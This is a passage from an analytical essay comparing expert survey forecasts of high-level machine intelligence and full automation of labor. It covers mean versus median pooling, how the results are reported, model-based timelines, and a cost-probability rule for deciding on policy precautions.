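The pooled forecast reaches 80% in 2103, before either of the forecasts above it, which reach 80% in 2110 and 2843. No average of those two dates could be earlier than both, so the cause is the switch from mean to median rather than pooling. Suppose 60 out of 100 people are certain that machines will reach the milestone by some year and the other 40 are certain they won't. The mean probability is 60%, but the median is 100% because more than half the people gave that answer. In early years the median is lower than the mean, because only a minority expect AI soon.

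Pooling the old way shows how much this matters. In 2110, the mean curves give 80% for HLMI and 50% for FAOL, so an equal-weight mean would be 65% that year and would not reach 80% until much later. Linear interpolation between the published points puts the pooled mean at 20% in about 2037, eleven years before Adamczewski's date. Only the 50% date stays roughly the same, in the 2070s.

Adamczewski rates his confidence that pooling is an improvement as "moderate" and his confidence in the median as "very low." He says he chose the median only because it gives the same answer whether you apply it to probabilities or to years. The middle of his forecast depends on pooling, but the two ends depend heavily on the median, the choice he trusts less. Unfortunately, he recommends that people who need a single sentence quote those two ends, by saying that AI experts think full automation is most likely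 to become feasible between 2048 and 2103.

A more basic objection is that the pooled date may not forecast any event. If a builder expects to have the walls up in March and the house finished in September, June is not a forecast of either. Pooling makes sense if both questions describe one event, but much less if respondents had two events in mind, and nobody has settled which is true.

There is a reply that doesn't require settling it. Say you care about one event, machines that can do all human work, and you aren't sure which question measured researchers' views of it better. Let w be the probability you give to the task question being the better guide. Then your estimate for any year t should be

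P(t) = w × H(t) + (1 − w) × F(t),

where H and F are the HLMI and FAOL probabilities. This is an ordinary weighted average, and it is reasonable even if the questions mean different things, because it describes your uncertainty and not the respondents'. But it supports the mean, not the median, and it gives no special status to equal weights. Someone who has read the arguments above and finds the occupation question more careful could put w at 0.3.

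Vasco Grilo, who writes about the cost-effectiveness of charities, shared the pooled forecast as evidence for longer timelines and offered a bet to anyone who expected AI much sooner than the median expert. He would pay $10,000 if a Metaculus question about superintelligent AI resolved by the end of 2028, and the other side would pay him if it didn't. One reader doubted the experts' expertise because at least a quarter of them were 100% sure of full automation by 2103. Grilo agreed that they were overconfident, as presumably were many people at the other extreme.

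The case for Grilo's side of the bet doesn't depend on the pooled forecast. At even odds, he should take it if he thinks superintelligence by the end of 2028 is less than 50% likely. The HLMI answers alone give HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 20% chance by 2031, and superintelligence is presumably no easier, so even someone who trusted the survey's earliest date would have wanted Grilo's side.

### Reporting both

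The survey team usually reports both dates, but in AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), Katja Grace led with the HLMI forecast and admitted that it was "biasedly not including data" from the FAOL questions. A year later, AI Impacts reported that the expected time to human-level performance had dropped "1-5 decades" between surveys, and noted that the two questions had, as always, received very different answers.

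"1-5 decades" is an honest summary, but it's easy to see why journalists don't use it. VentureBeat reported both milestones in its article on the 2023 results but put only the earlier one in the headline, as a 50% chance that AI beats humans at all tasks in 20 years. Adamczewski calls trying to prevent this by reporting the results separately "largely futile." He may be right about headlines, but that doesn't mean models and policy papers, whose readers have more patience, should discard the difference between the two dates.

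Much of the problem is that people report two medians. "2047 or 2116" invites the reader to choose one, or to conclude that nobody knows anything. Two probabilities for the same year are easier to use:

In 2023, AI researchers gave machines an 18% chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people within ten years. A similar group gave a 6% chance when asked about every occupation instead of every task.

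This is hardly longer than the usual sentence about 2047. It also avoids the curves, since its figures are averages of the answers people typed in the fixed-years format. A writer with room for one more sentence could add how much individuals disagreed. In Adamczewski's pooled analysis, the middle half of respondents gave anything from a 1% to a 60% chance by 2048.

### Using neither

Some forecasters rely mainly on evidence other than surveys. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a month-by-month scenario and lists extrapolated trends, wargames, expert feedback, experience at OpenAI and earlier forecasting successes as its basis. 80,000 Hours reviews the surveys but says it mostly prefers to reason "bottom up," from what drives AI progress.

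A date from a model with stated assumptions has a clear advantage over a survey date because you can check the assumptions. If a model predicts that AI will automate coding by a certain year because the length of task AI can handle doubles every few months, you can check the doubling time and change your mind. A survey date comes without assumptions to check, so when it turns out wrong, you don't learn which one was at fault.

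But models still depend on judgment. Somebody has to decide which trend to extrapolate and when it will stop, and "feedback from experts" is a sort of smaller survey without a published questionnaire. Models' dates also change. Cotra's model gave 2052 in 2020, and two years later her own median was 2040, a change about as large as the HLMI date's between 2022 and 2023. A model's headline date can also need clarifying, just as a survey's can. Kokotajlo and colleagues had to add a note in November 2025 explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

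Another reason to use neither date is that both may describe the wrong event. One reader argued in a LessWrong comment on *‘high level machine intelligence’ (HLMI) and ‘full automation of labor’ (FAOL)* that AI could kill everyone before either milestone arrived, so forecasts of them are a poor guide to how close the danger is. The same point applies to less extreme dangers. An AI that is excellent at breaking into computers but can't unclog a drain would fall short of both milestones, and a government would still want to have prepared for it. A policy meant to address a particular danger could therefore come too late even if it were timed to a perfectly accurate HLMI forecast.

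Modelers whose model already has its own mechanism should keep the survey out of the inputs and use it afterwards as a rough check. If a model needs an outside probability of full automation, they should run it once with the HLMI answers and once with the FAOL answers, and report whether the conclusion changes. If it does, they should tell readers that the result depends on an unexplained effect of question wording.

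### A decision about 2033

Policymakers often need to decide only whether a precaution is worth taking, which doesn't require a date. For that decision, the contradiction between milestone dates matters less than it might seem.

Suppose that machines able to do all human work would cost an unprepared country 100 billion dollars if they arrived by 2033, and that a precaution bought now would prevent the whole loss. If p is the probability that they arrive by then, the precaution saves p × 100 billion on average. More generally, with cost C and averted loss L, it pays if

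C / L < p.

In 2023, the mean answer was 18.3% among people asked about tasks and 6.0% among those asked about occupations. So the precaution is worth up to $18.3 billion based on the first group's answers and up to $6 billion based on the second's.

| Cost of the precaution | Cost divided by loss | HLMI answers (18.3%) | FAOL answers (6.0%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 3% | Act | Act |
| 10 billion | 10% | Act | Wait |
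| 25 billion | 25% | Wait | Wait |

A government considering the 3 billion or the 25 billion program can ignore the dispute about tasks and occupations. Which question you believe matters only between 6.0% and 18.3%. 80,000 Hours makes a similar argument with an airplane: if 30% of experts say your plane will explode and 70% say it won't, you shouldn't board just because the experts disagree. That is right, but the case is easy because missing a flight is a tiny loss compared with dying. It belongs in the top row of the table, where nearly any probability gives the same answer.

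In the middle row you don't have to pick a side either. Using the weighted average from before, the 10 billion program pays if

w × 18.3 + (1 − w) × 6.0 > 10,

which happens when w is above about 0.33. So a minister who thinks there is even a one-in-three chance that the HLMI answers are the better guide should pay for it. With equal weights the probability is about 12%, and the program pays. People may find it much easier to agree that w is "at least a third" than to agree on why the two groups answered differently.

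These figures are means, which matters because the median answers for ten years were 10% for HLMI and 0% for FAOL, and at a probability of zero no precaution would be worth paying for. A government that treats every respondent as equally likely to be right should use the mean, because it includes the minority who thought the milestone could happen soon. The answer format makes less difference. The averaged curves that combine both formats give roughly 24% for HLMI by 2033 and a little under 10% for FAOL. Every entry in the table stays the same with these figures, though the 25 billion program only just fails.

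The disputed range is wider for later dates. For 2043 the mean answers were 34.7% and 12.3%, so if a precaution costs between about an eighth and a third of the loss it would prevent, whether it is worth taking depends on which question's answers are used. The contradiction therefore matters more to someone designing a pension system than to someone deciding whether to fund a testing laboratory next year.

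This analysis takes the answers at face value, which is generous. The rule also assumes that the government must decide now or never, when it could often start small and expand later. The figures date from October 2023, and a reader in late 2026 should probably raise both probabilities, given AI Impacts' newer wave and the milestones AI has since reached early. If both probabilities doubled, to 36.6% and 12%, the 10 billion program would be worth its cost on either set of answers, while the case for the 25 billion program would depend on which set was used.
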